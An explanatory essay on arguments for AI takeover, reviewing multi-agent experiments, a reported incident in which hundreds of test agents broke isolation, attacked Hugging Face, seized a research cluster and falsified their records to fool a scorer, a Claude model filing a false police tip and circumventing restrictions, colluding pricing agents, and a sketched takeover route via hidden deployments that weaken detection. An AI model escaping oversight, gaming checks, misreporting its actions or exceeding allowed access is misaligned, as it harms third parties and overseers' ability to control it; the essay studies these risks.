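In experiments, copies of a model often behave much more alike than people would. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all tried to get their own jobs through by sending constant requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

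Different models can also tend towards the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents received the same warning before choosing a route. The agents kept avoiding the better road, while people's choices varied. Of the 240 people, 129 had an average journey of less than 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. Two other model families also shifted towards avoiding the road, though less completely. So having several developers may provide less variety than it seems to.

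In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers how dangerous behaviour could arise in many copies of an AI system at once. Copies inside an AI company might read the same code or visit the same website, and something there could trigger the same bad behaviour in all of them, even if they had no secret long-term goal or plan to coordinate. Anderson therefore recommends that the AI systems that monitor others always be different models from the ones they monitor, ideally from a different family.

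One advantage of a shared flaw is that a developer who finds it can correct every copy of the system. This helps only if the flaw shows up before it does irreversible damage.

### Would the systems fight each other?

The first very powerful system might not allow any rivals to develop. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race in which the first system prepares an attack on the others and the second prepares a defence. There is a single winner if:

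attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how many days the second system is behind the first. If an attack takes about 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the lag is 60, the first system almost certainly wins. If the attack takes 30 days and the lag is 15, the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3%.

Takeoff speed doesn't affect the result if it is the same for both systems. The result depends on whether the leader is far enough ahead to attack before anyone else can prepare. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals are months behind, so an attack that took a few weeks would be quick enough. But the model assumes that the first system wants to disable its rivals, so it provides no evidence that AI systems would seek power.

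If rival AIs survive, a slow attempt at takeover could turn into a conflict among them. A system whose goal is to turn the world into paperclips threatens both people and any system whose goal is to turn it into pencils. Waiting would make each system stronger, but it would also give more rivals time to appear. The next version of a system might itself be a rival, if the developer had given it different goals.

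Suppose a hypothetical AI has a 1% chance of defeating humanity today, when it is the only AI. If it waits, it would also have to fight every other AI that exists by then, each with an equal chance of winning. If its chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, then after six years it has a 64% chance of defeating humanity and there are about 11 AIs. Its overall chance of winning has risen to nearly 6%, so waiting was the better choice. If the two growth rates are swapped, its overall chance falls to about 0.2%, and it would do better to attack immediately, despite a 99% chance of failure.

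A world of the second kind would have many failed attacks, and AIs might report each other to the authorities or join forces against whichever one was closest to winning. People would get plenty of warning. This makes stories in which many AIs quietly gain power for decades less plausible, at least if the AIs have incompatible goals and care about nothing else. The early attacks could still do enormous damage, as they do in Sotala's fourth scenario.

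The best reply is that the AIs could make a deal. Fighting wastes resources, so two systems that can predict who would win have a reason to divide the gains instead. A system that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue paperclips could agree on a mixture that reflects their relative strength. They could also defeat humanity first and settle their differences afterwards. Among people, such deals often fail because each side hides its strength or can't trust the other's promises. AI systems might find it easier to reach a deal if they could inspect each other's code or were similar enough to predict each other. But they would also have a lot to gain from cheating, and there would be no outside authority to enforce the deal.

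Anthropic's test of a much smaller conflict shows that copies of one model don't automatically form one group. Anthropic gave three copies access to one computer and told each to rewrite a program in a different language, without mentioning the others. The copies soon assumed that somebody was deliberately getting in their way. They locked each other's accounts and wrote increasingly aggressive malicious software, some of it disguised as another agent's work.

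Over 120 runs per model, agents running Mythos 5 ended the fight with a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. But in several runs, copies of Mythos 5 decided among themselves whose instructions to follow. They held a competition to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up the tasks that their users had set.

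Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense without a truce or a leader. In a pricing game, Anthropic told three to eight agents to maximise their own profits. When the agents could talk privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny when they couldn't talk at all, by watching a public list. Anyone relying on competition between AIs for safety would have to explain why that competition wouldn't disappear in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives another reason to expect more cooperation, since developers want agents that can divide up a large task.

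### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat people without being smarter than them, if enough human-level systems worked together.

Karnofsky's number comes from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second:

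10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers that trained the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they already had. To avoid being switched off, they could recruit human allies to buy property and servers for them.

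The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million. The estimate also measures how much thinking the copies could do, not how much power they would have. A company that suddenly gained 300 million workers would struggle to find useful jobs for them all, and new medicines or machines would still need to be tested and manufactured. Meanwhile, other companies and governments would be trying to catch up. These delays make a takeover within the first year less plausible, but they matter less if the copies can wait.

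The argument probably doesn't depend on the exact number. A few million AI systems that could hack and do science at an expert level around the clock could be very dangerous, particularly if a government had already given them a secure site with its own power supply to protect them from foreign spies.

Whether the AIs cooperate matters much more than how many there are, and Karnofsky assumes they do. He asks what would happen if people consistently built AI systems that worked together to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would do so for later. Given that assumption, he is right that a balance of power between companies or countries wouldn't help, because the AIs on every side would be working together. Without that assumption, the 300 million copies could be working for people with opposing interests, and some might help stop the others. His essay is a good reply to anyone who thinks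 human-level AI couldn't be strong enough to take over, but it doesn't show that a large number of AIs would be on the same side.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Two studies from late 2026 compared groups of AI agents with a single agent doing the same work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves safely alone also behaves safely in a team. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

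In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible to do together. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would bring the average above $1,400. The agents had to either leave too many patients with sepsis untreated or exceed the cost limit.

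Teams usually chose to save more money than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer couldn't have predicted how a team would behave from the model's general ability or from its results on the other task.

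Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main cause in the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for about 84% of the gap in that task, but much less of it in the news task. Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them.

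In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. They created 77 scenarios in which the people needed the same limited resource, and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, as a percentage of the best possible result.

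| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to communicate | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | A leader told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| Time to add code before a release | 92% | 81% | Telling the agents which changes mattered most |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | Strict instructions to book urgent patients the same day |

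In the fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as a team did. The team's ordering agent often placed the order before seeing the relevant message. Making it read its messages first helped considerably.

Larger groups could be less active as well as less organised. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission, while Opus 5 agents never did. But with the new instructions, Opus 5 teams at the clinic scored 95%, well above the single agent, although the single agent hadn't received those instructions.

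### From small groups to takeover

These results weaken the case that having more aligned systems gives more protection. In the 10% example, each system is either aligned or not, but the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied were made up of copies of a model that behaved more safely when it worked alone. Ten aligned systems could all fail to act on a danger because each leaves it to the others. If people want AI systems to guard against a takeover, they will probably have to give particular systems that responsibility and the authority to act.

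A single system that noticed the danger would also have to convince the others. Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong answer, and finding the right one required facts that only individual agents had. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

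None of these experiments tested a takeover, and the agents in the two studies weren't trying to gain power over people. A team that misses sepsis cases to save money is making a bad decision rather than rebelling. The tasks also involved conflicting goals or user requests by design, which makes failures more common than in ordinary work. We therefore can't infer from these studies how often misaligned systems would unite against humanity, or whether aligned systems could stop them.

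Poor coordination could make a takeover less likely. Agents that can't share a computing budget would have trouble organising a secret revolt across thousands of companies. But this protection may not last, because coordination failures are expensive and developers have a strong reason to fix them. Better coordination would make AI systems more useful for catching a misaligned system, but it would also help misaligned systems work together.

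## Can a general description be tested against events?

In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or more. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without giving a mechanism. The questions were also unclear about what the AI would be able to do and when.

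Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. This is a reasonable defence of the survey, but it doesn't answer van Erven, because researchers might all believe something that nobody can check. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He doubted that most people who answer such surveys analyse the risk carefully, and nobody asks them to back up their predictions.

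Van Erven's complaint leads to a more serious one. If nobody can explain how a takeover would happen, it is hard to know what signs to expect beforehand, and a claim that fits whatever people see isn't worth much. A takeover would confirm the claim, but too late for the confirmation to be useful.

People can test some claims without knowing the mechanism. Doctors showed in the 1950s that smokers were far more likely to get lung cancer, well before anyone could explain in detail how smoke caused tumours. But they had thousands of patients to compare, and no AI takeover has happened, so any test of the general argument has to check what it implies about smaller, earlier events.

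### What should happen before a takeover

The table lists five expectations about those events that follow from Carlsmith's premises, along with the kind of evidence that would count against each.

| Expectation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Companies rely more and more on AI that makes plans and understands what extra access would do for it. | Simpler tools turn out to do most of the valuable work. |
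| Some systems pursue unintended goals even though their developers tried to prevent it. | Unintended behaviour becomes rare as systems improve, even in unfamiliar situations. |
| Systems with different tasks go after the same means, such as access, computing power and staying in operation. | Capable systems that could easily get extra access usually leave it alone. |
| More capable systems do this on a larger scale. | Incidents stay small or shrink as abilities grow. |
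| Some systems hide what they are doing from people who could stop them. | Systems report their own misbehaviour and each other's. |

Each of these expectations could turn out to be wrong, even though none specifies a company, a date or a method. But they are loose enough that a sceptic and a believer could look at the same ten incidents and disagree about whether misbehaviour had become "rare", unless they had agreed on a number first. Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion in damage is more exact, but nothing so far has come close to it. Forecasts with dates are easier to score, and the *AI 2027* team has scored its own.

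The expectation that dangerous AI systems would hide their intentions makes the argument especially hard to test. Bad behavior seems to support the argument, but if AI systems behave well, a believer can reply that they are still too weak to gain anything by rebelling, or that they are waiting. Either reply could be true, but using one every time makes the argument impossible to test.

### The Hugging Face incident

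In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI later let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI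 accepted the 700 figure as accurate. The agents had broken out of the isolation OpenAI set up for the test, and some falsified parts of the records of their actions.

Most of these agents were trying to pass tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to also check how they had got each answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and then fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

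The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened, when Hugging Face had already announced a break-in. OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the attack, delayed its largest training runs and called the incident a "warning shot".

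The general argument would lead people to expect some of this. The agents pursued something nobody intended and collected access and passwords along the way. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour of recruitment. Most agents gave several reasons, and the table lists the main ones.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
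|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row is the closest to power-seeking in its own right, but these numbers are rough. The investigators had no time to check the sorting in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out deliberate deception in its analysis.

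Other findings fit the argument less well. The agents thought constantly about fooling the scorer and often about getting past automated security, but they rarely seemed concerned with hiding from people. They didn't turn to people for help either. Between three and six agents considered reporting what the others were doing, and none did. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. This fits oddly with the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep operating, unless the agent's goal had become the success of the group.

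### What surprised an investigator

Cotra had written about AI takeover for years before joining the investigation, and afterwards listed five surprises. Each came from a mistaken belief about an attack that had already happened and that OpenAI had partly described. Because these beliefs weren't forecasts, they are not evidence that a prediction failed, but they do show that someone can know the general argument well and still get a lot wrong about an actual event.

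| What Cotra had assumed | What the records showed | What the general argument implied |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents had escaped separately, or one agent had started several others. | About 1,200 separate agents were in contact. | Nothing. It leaves the number open. |
| Reports of agents leaving notes were perhaps garbled, or the agents had come across each other's files by accident. | The agents ran several active message boards. | Nothing definite. Agents might cooperate or compete. |
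| The agents wanted to steal the answers. | They had the answers and wanted to fool the scorer. | Only that the goal would be one nobody intended. |
| Agents would mostly look after their own tasks. | Many helped others at a cost to themselves. | If anything, the opposite. |
| Agents had not yet made sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour. | They put great effort into falsifying their records. | That some would hide things, though mainly from people. |

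Because of these gaps, a company that expected one agent to escape might check each agent's record separately and miss a project spread across hundreds of agents. If it expected agents to steal answers, it would guard the answers, which these agents no longer needed. The general argument gave people a reason to watch for unauthorised access, but OpenAI couldn't have learned from it where to look.

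Carlsmith's argument also fits these events imperfectly because it concerns systems that do well in tests, whereas these agents misbehaved during one, without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products. OpenAI later measured how often its models would attack infrastructure during the same test, and found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging about the products, though a model that behaves well only with these additions would have to keep running with them.

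### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

*The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who rejected the idea that the system had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Woodward said. He thought it had simply found a way to cheat.

Woodward spoke the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, more than a month before the two August reports, which make this reading harder to defend. Agents had instructions to use one particular flaw in the software, with a warning that other approaches would fail. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join for that reason. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended,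 as long as nobody took it to mean the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

Woodward still has a point about motive, since almost everything the agents did can be traced to the test. But that doesn't rule out power-seeking, which can serve even a narrow goal. The agents took access nobody had granted them because they thought it might help them pass, as instrumental convergence would lead people to expect.

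For takeover, it matters more whether the agents would have kept seeking access once the test no longer gave them a reason to. Nobody knows, because most of them stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, before anyone could see what they would do after passing. An outside process probably shut them down. The investigation's terms also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has partly explained the role of training. It reported that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training rewarded it.

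### "Halfway" to takeover

Cotra found the Hugging Face incident much more alarming than Woodward did. Six months earlier, in the typical known case of an AI cheating, one agent edited a test or opened a file of answers. Compared with that, Cotra wrote, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. It involved far more agents, which worked together on longer and more ambitious projects and put more effort into deception.

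"Halfway" here means a distance along several scales at once, not a 50% probability. Nobody can say how long those scales are, because the event at the far end has never happened. Someone else could accept every fact in the investigation and still put the incident a tenth of the way along.

Readers of Cotra's essay soon asked how AI would take over. One listed possibilities from superhuman nanotechnology to a robot coup and doubted that most could happen within six months. Their complaint was the same as van Erven's, but they took the danger more seriously.

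Cotra responded with an explanation in which agents might first set up a hidden operation on the AI company's own computers. They could then bring newer, more capable models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed over more of its work, they could come to control the development of later AI, and by then governments and armies might depend on AI too. The six-month forecast covers only whether agents would be *able* to take the first step.

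The longer version is easier to test. By about the end of February 2027, a company could check in a controlled experiment whether its best agents can keep such an operation hidden. Failing to find a real operation would be weaker evidence, because a successful one would be hard to find. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview treats a lasting rogue deployment inside the company as one of several routes to harm, and has a section on observations that could change its assessment. Writing those down in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

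### A false tip to the police

Most unintended behaviour is much less dramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways it shouldn't have. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around limits on its web tool and on data that required payment or a special key. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins by Claude models that it had reported in July and September.

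In the best-known case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page had a form for submitting information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude wrote that it might have information and made up a sighting. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, almost three months later, and then found it in their records, marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions had forbidden several kinds of action but "did not rule out form submissions".

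This was a bad mistake, but the tip gave Claude no access, money or influence, so a general tendency to seek power does little to explain it. Careless instructions that the model followed too literally are a better explanation. The cases in which Claude got around restrictions are more relevant. Anthropic attributes most of that behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes the more serious break-ins to poor security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

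The frequency of such behaviour depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of the company's models at work, which found the four break-ins it already knew about and nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In that test, the model was told to break into a simulated network and had access to the real internet, without the usual cyber safeguards. Quoting only one of these rates could make the problem look negligible or routine.

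### How much should the incidents change anyone's mind?

Suppose there are two possible explanations for incidents like these. The first is *general power-seeking*, in which training has given the models a tendency to seek access and influence, whatever their task. The second is *ordinary reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. A reward-hacking model takes extra access only when it expects the access to help its score.

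Someone might start with a probability of 20% for general power-seeking and 80% for ordinary reward hacking. Imagine that a serious incident within a year has a 60% chance of happening if the models are power-seeking and a 40% chance if they are only reward hacking. All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(incident, if power-seeking) ÷ P(incident, if reward hacking)

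The odds start at 1 to 4. Multiplying by 60/40 makes them 1.5 to 4, so the probability of general power-seeking rises from 20% to about 27%.

The change is modest because reward hacking predicted the incident nearly as well. The US standards agency NIST describes an earlier experiment in which researchers made impossible versions of common AI tests. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Anyone who knew that result could have expected trouble from thousands of capable agents with impossible tasks, even without a theory of takeover.

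Choosing a weaker alternative to power-seeking can easily inflate the result. If the only alternative were that models reliably do as they are told, an incident might have had a 2% chance under that alternative, and the same calculation would give 88%.

The rule also applies to people who explain away any evidence against their view. With the original numbers, a year without a serious incident has a 40% chance under power-seeking and a 60% chance under reward hacking, so it should lower the probability of power-seeking from 20% to about 14%. Someone who would have dismissed the quiet year as uninformative can't consistently count the incident as support.

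Finer details can point in different directions, as in this continuation of the example.

| Observation | Chance if power-seeking | Chance if reward hacking | Probability of power-seeking, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious incident happens during a test | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Many agents want access with no clear use for their own task | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Agents rarely try to hide from people | 30% | 60% | 11% |
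| All three | 9% | 6% | 27% |

The last row multiplies the chances, which is correct only if the three observations are independent under each explanation. The same condition applies when counting incidents. Four independent incidents, each with the original 60% and 40% chances, would raise the probability from 20% to about 56%. But Anthropic's four break-ins are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they all happened in tests that one outside partner had built, and in every case a setup mistake had connected the model to the real internet.

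A change in the probability of power-seeking produces a smaller change in the probability of takeover. If takeover had a 30% chance under general power-seeking and a 2% chance under ordinary reward hacking, and these were the only two possibilities, an increase in the probability of power-seeking from 20% to about 27% would raise the total probability of takeover from 7.6% to 9.6%.

The 2% may be too low, because the two explanations aren't fully separate. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2025 about a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, though it hadn't been trained to do so. If learning to cheat can lead to such behaviour, evidence of ordinary reward hacking is less reassuring than it seems.

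The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence about what AI systems can do. Hundreds of agents divided up a difficult project and achieved things none of them could have done alone, although they also ignored each other's requests and spoiled each other's work. Earlier experiments with small teams had instead suggested that poor coordination might hinder a takeover.

It is also evidence about human control, though this is more mixed. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the message board in late May but failed to recognise how serious they were. However, OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

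### Finding out what a model wants

More incidents of the same kind would do little to help distinguish the two explanations, because we would expect them under either one. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* predicts that this problem will get worse, since more capable models will have more plausible reasons for any suspicious action. Investigators therefore need situations in which different possible motives would lead to different behaviour. Impossible tasks are a poor choice, because they give even a model with no interest in power a reason to look for a workaround.

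*Why did my model do that?* describes practice investigations of models that cheated, deceived people or deliberately underperformed, where the behavior had several possible motives. The investigations aim to clear a model as well as to find evidence against it, depending on the facts. Anthropic also writes simulated jobs in which a failure would do harm, then observes how models behave. In a simulation like this, a developer could offer an agent extra access after its score is final, or tell it halfway through that the access can't affect the score.

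Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a real case that resembles such a test. A Claude model that had broken into a company's systems realised during part of its run that the systems had no connection to its task, and stopped. Ordinary reward hacking predicts this better than general power-seeking does. It would be much more worrying if an agent kept hidden access after it had nothing left to gain from the test. That behaviour might have a 20% chance under general power-seeking and only a 1% chance under ordinary reward hacking. With those figures, a single well-checked case would raise the probability of general power-seeking from a prior of 20% to 83%.

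## What do detailed scenarios add, and how do they mislead?

Designing a test like that requires imagining what an agent might do with hidden access once that access no longer affected its score, which is already a small scenario. Longer scenarios can show that at least one route to takeover makes sense from start to finish, reveal their writers' assumptions, suggest early warning signs, and give people something to practise against. They can also make an unlikely future seem more probable than it is.

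### An answer to "But how?"

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask "But how?" They sorted the ways AI could help kill all or almost all humans into five categories, by who intends the killing, and told a story for each. Extinction and takeover only partly overlap, so the last column covers whether each story would also be a takeover.

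| Who intends to kill | Story | Is it an AI takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, most jobs and elected office. Solar panels replace farms because they earn more, and people starve. | Yes |
| States | Countries give drone fleets fixed rules for striking back. Each attack triggers a bigger one until almost everyone is dead. | Doubtful. People wrote the rules, though they can't stop the drones. |
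| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their governments. One releases a deadly disease and keeps the vaccine to bargain with. | No |
| Individuals | Terrorists and their AI systems practise a worldwide attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out. | No |
| AI itself | A social media AI bribes an employee to copy a more general AI for it. The two seize the internet, win a war with human allies and later use the living world as raw material. | Yes |

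Any such event must fit at least one category, because "nobody" covers whatever the other four leave out. But each category has only one story, and Critch and Tsimerman gave no probabilities. One coherent story is a good reply to someone who thinks AI couldn't possibly cause extinction, but it is much less persuasive to someone who thinks the chance is one in a million.

The stories also make it easier to see what would have to go wrong. In the farm story, people starve because robots outspend and outvote them. If robots never got the vote, people could pass a law to protect farmland, so the story depends on a political decision to let robots vote, which "AI makes humans obsolete" wouldn't bring to mind.

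For years, few people wrote accounts like these. Paul Christiano, who wrote some of them, guessed at several reasons. Any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, so people doubt that it's useful and prefer vaguer ones. It isn't clear what anyone should do with a finished story. Many of the people most interested in the future expected a very fast takeoff, which leaves less to describe. A good scenario is also slow and difficult to write, and a reader with the right background will probably find an obvious mistake in it, which others may treat as refuting the whole view.

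Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* makes the related complaint that the few existing stories put readers off with implausible technology, such as nanotechnology developed overnight. The essay therefore rules out advanced nanotechnology, AI that repeatedly improves itself, and manipulation beyond the skill of the best human con artist. It concludes that an AI with fast reactions, excellent memory and better planning could still be dangerous. This is a useful way to build a scenario because readers can't dismiss the danger just by dismissing nanotechnology. But the essay assumes the AI has a harmful goal, so its conclusion covers only what such a system could do.

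### One reader's experience

The mathematician Timothy Gowers planned to write about the five categories, but his post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), became mostly a reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He found the book useful for organising his thoughts, though he still meant to discuss the categories. Jacob Tsimerman, who helped devise them, won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute, mainly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

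His original doubt may help explain the change. In January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. A general argument about why AI systems would come to pursue goals addresses that doubt directly. Five stories about how people might die do little to answer it, because four don't involve an AI that wants to kill anyone and the fifth mostly takes that desire for granted.

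Gowers is only one reader, and his experience isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of writing. The book has its own long fictional scenario, and in the meantime he had also learned some of the more disturbing details of the Hugging Face attack. But his experience suggests that a scenario helps most when it addresses the step that a particular reader doubts.

### What a story takes for granted

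Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 people.

Writing a scenario in chronological order makes it harder to skip a step. Someone can say in a sentence that AI will take over the economy, but a month-by-month account has to include who builds the robots and what the government is doing. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. They also wanted to be concrete so that people could check years later who had been right.

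AI 2027 says it was written without a particular ending in mind. The first ending finished was the one in which humans lose control, and a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises came later. This is weak evidence that the premises lead to disaster, since people with different expectations could have followed the same procedure and reached a different ending.

The same group later used a scenario to examine a policy. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, instead of in 2030 as it would have without the agreement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The group calls this scenario "Plan A" because they think it should happen, though they don't expect it to.

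They do, however, mean the story's consequences as predictions. If the two countries make the agreement and secret AI projects quickly ruin it, that would count heavily against the plan, but 2029 passing without an agreement won't show they were wrong about what one would do.

The AI Futures Project calls this method *scenario scrutiny*. The writer tries to tell a detailed, plausible story in which a policy succeeds. The group thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test, because the story would be hard to write or would contain side effects that supporters hadn't mentioned. It also gives a believable explanation for why people rarely try this, which is that testing their own policy may embarrass them and testing a rival's takes a lot of work.

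*AI 2040* got some scrutiny of this kind on the day it came out. One reader, who admired its detail, commented that it seemed to assume American political leaders would see AI and competition with China as a single problem by 2028. The reader also asked why the government wouldn't take over the AI companies. The government would have strong reasons to do so if it believed superintelligence was near, and little reason to make a deal with China if it didn't.

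This objection is serious, and it would have been hard to make against a general call for international cooperation, which doesn't mention who owns the companies. But after a year of work, the plan still left its political assumptions unstated, according to this reader. Writing a scenario gives other people a better chance to find the gaps, though its writers may still miss them.

### Early signs and rehearsals

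People can also use a scenario's numbers to check whether events are running early or late. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed measures to watch during the year. In *AI 2027*, AI makes the software side of AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion.

They also planned to track the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time. In a world moving at the scenario's pace, that length would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026 under their original model, but about a year under their newer one. So even a sign that looks exact can depend on the model used to produce it. A result of two months would be ahead of schedule under the original model and far behind under the newer one.

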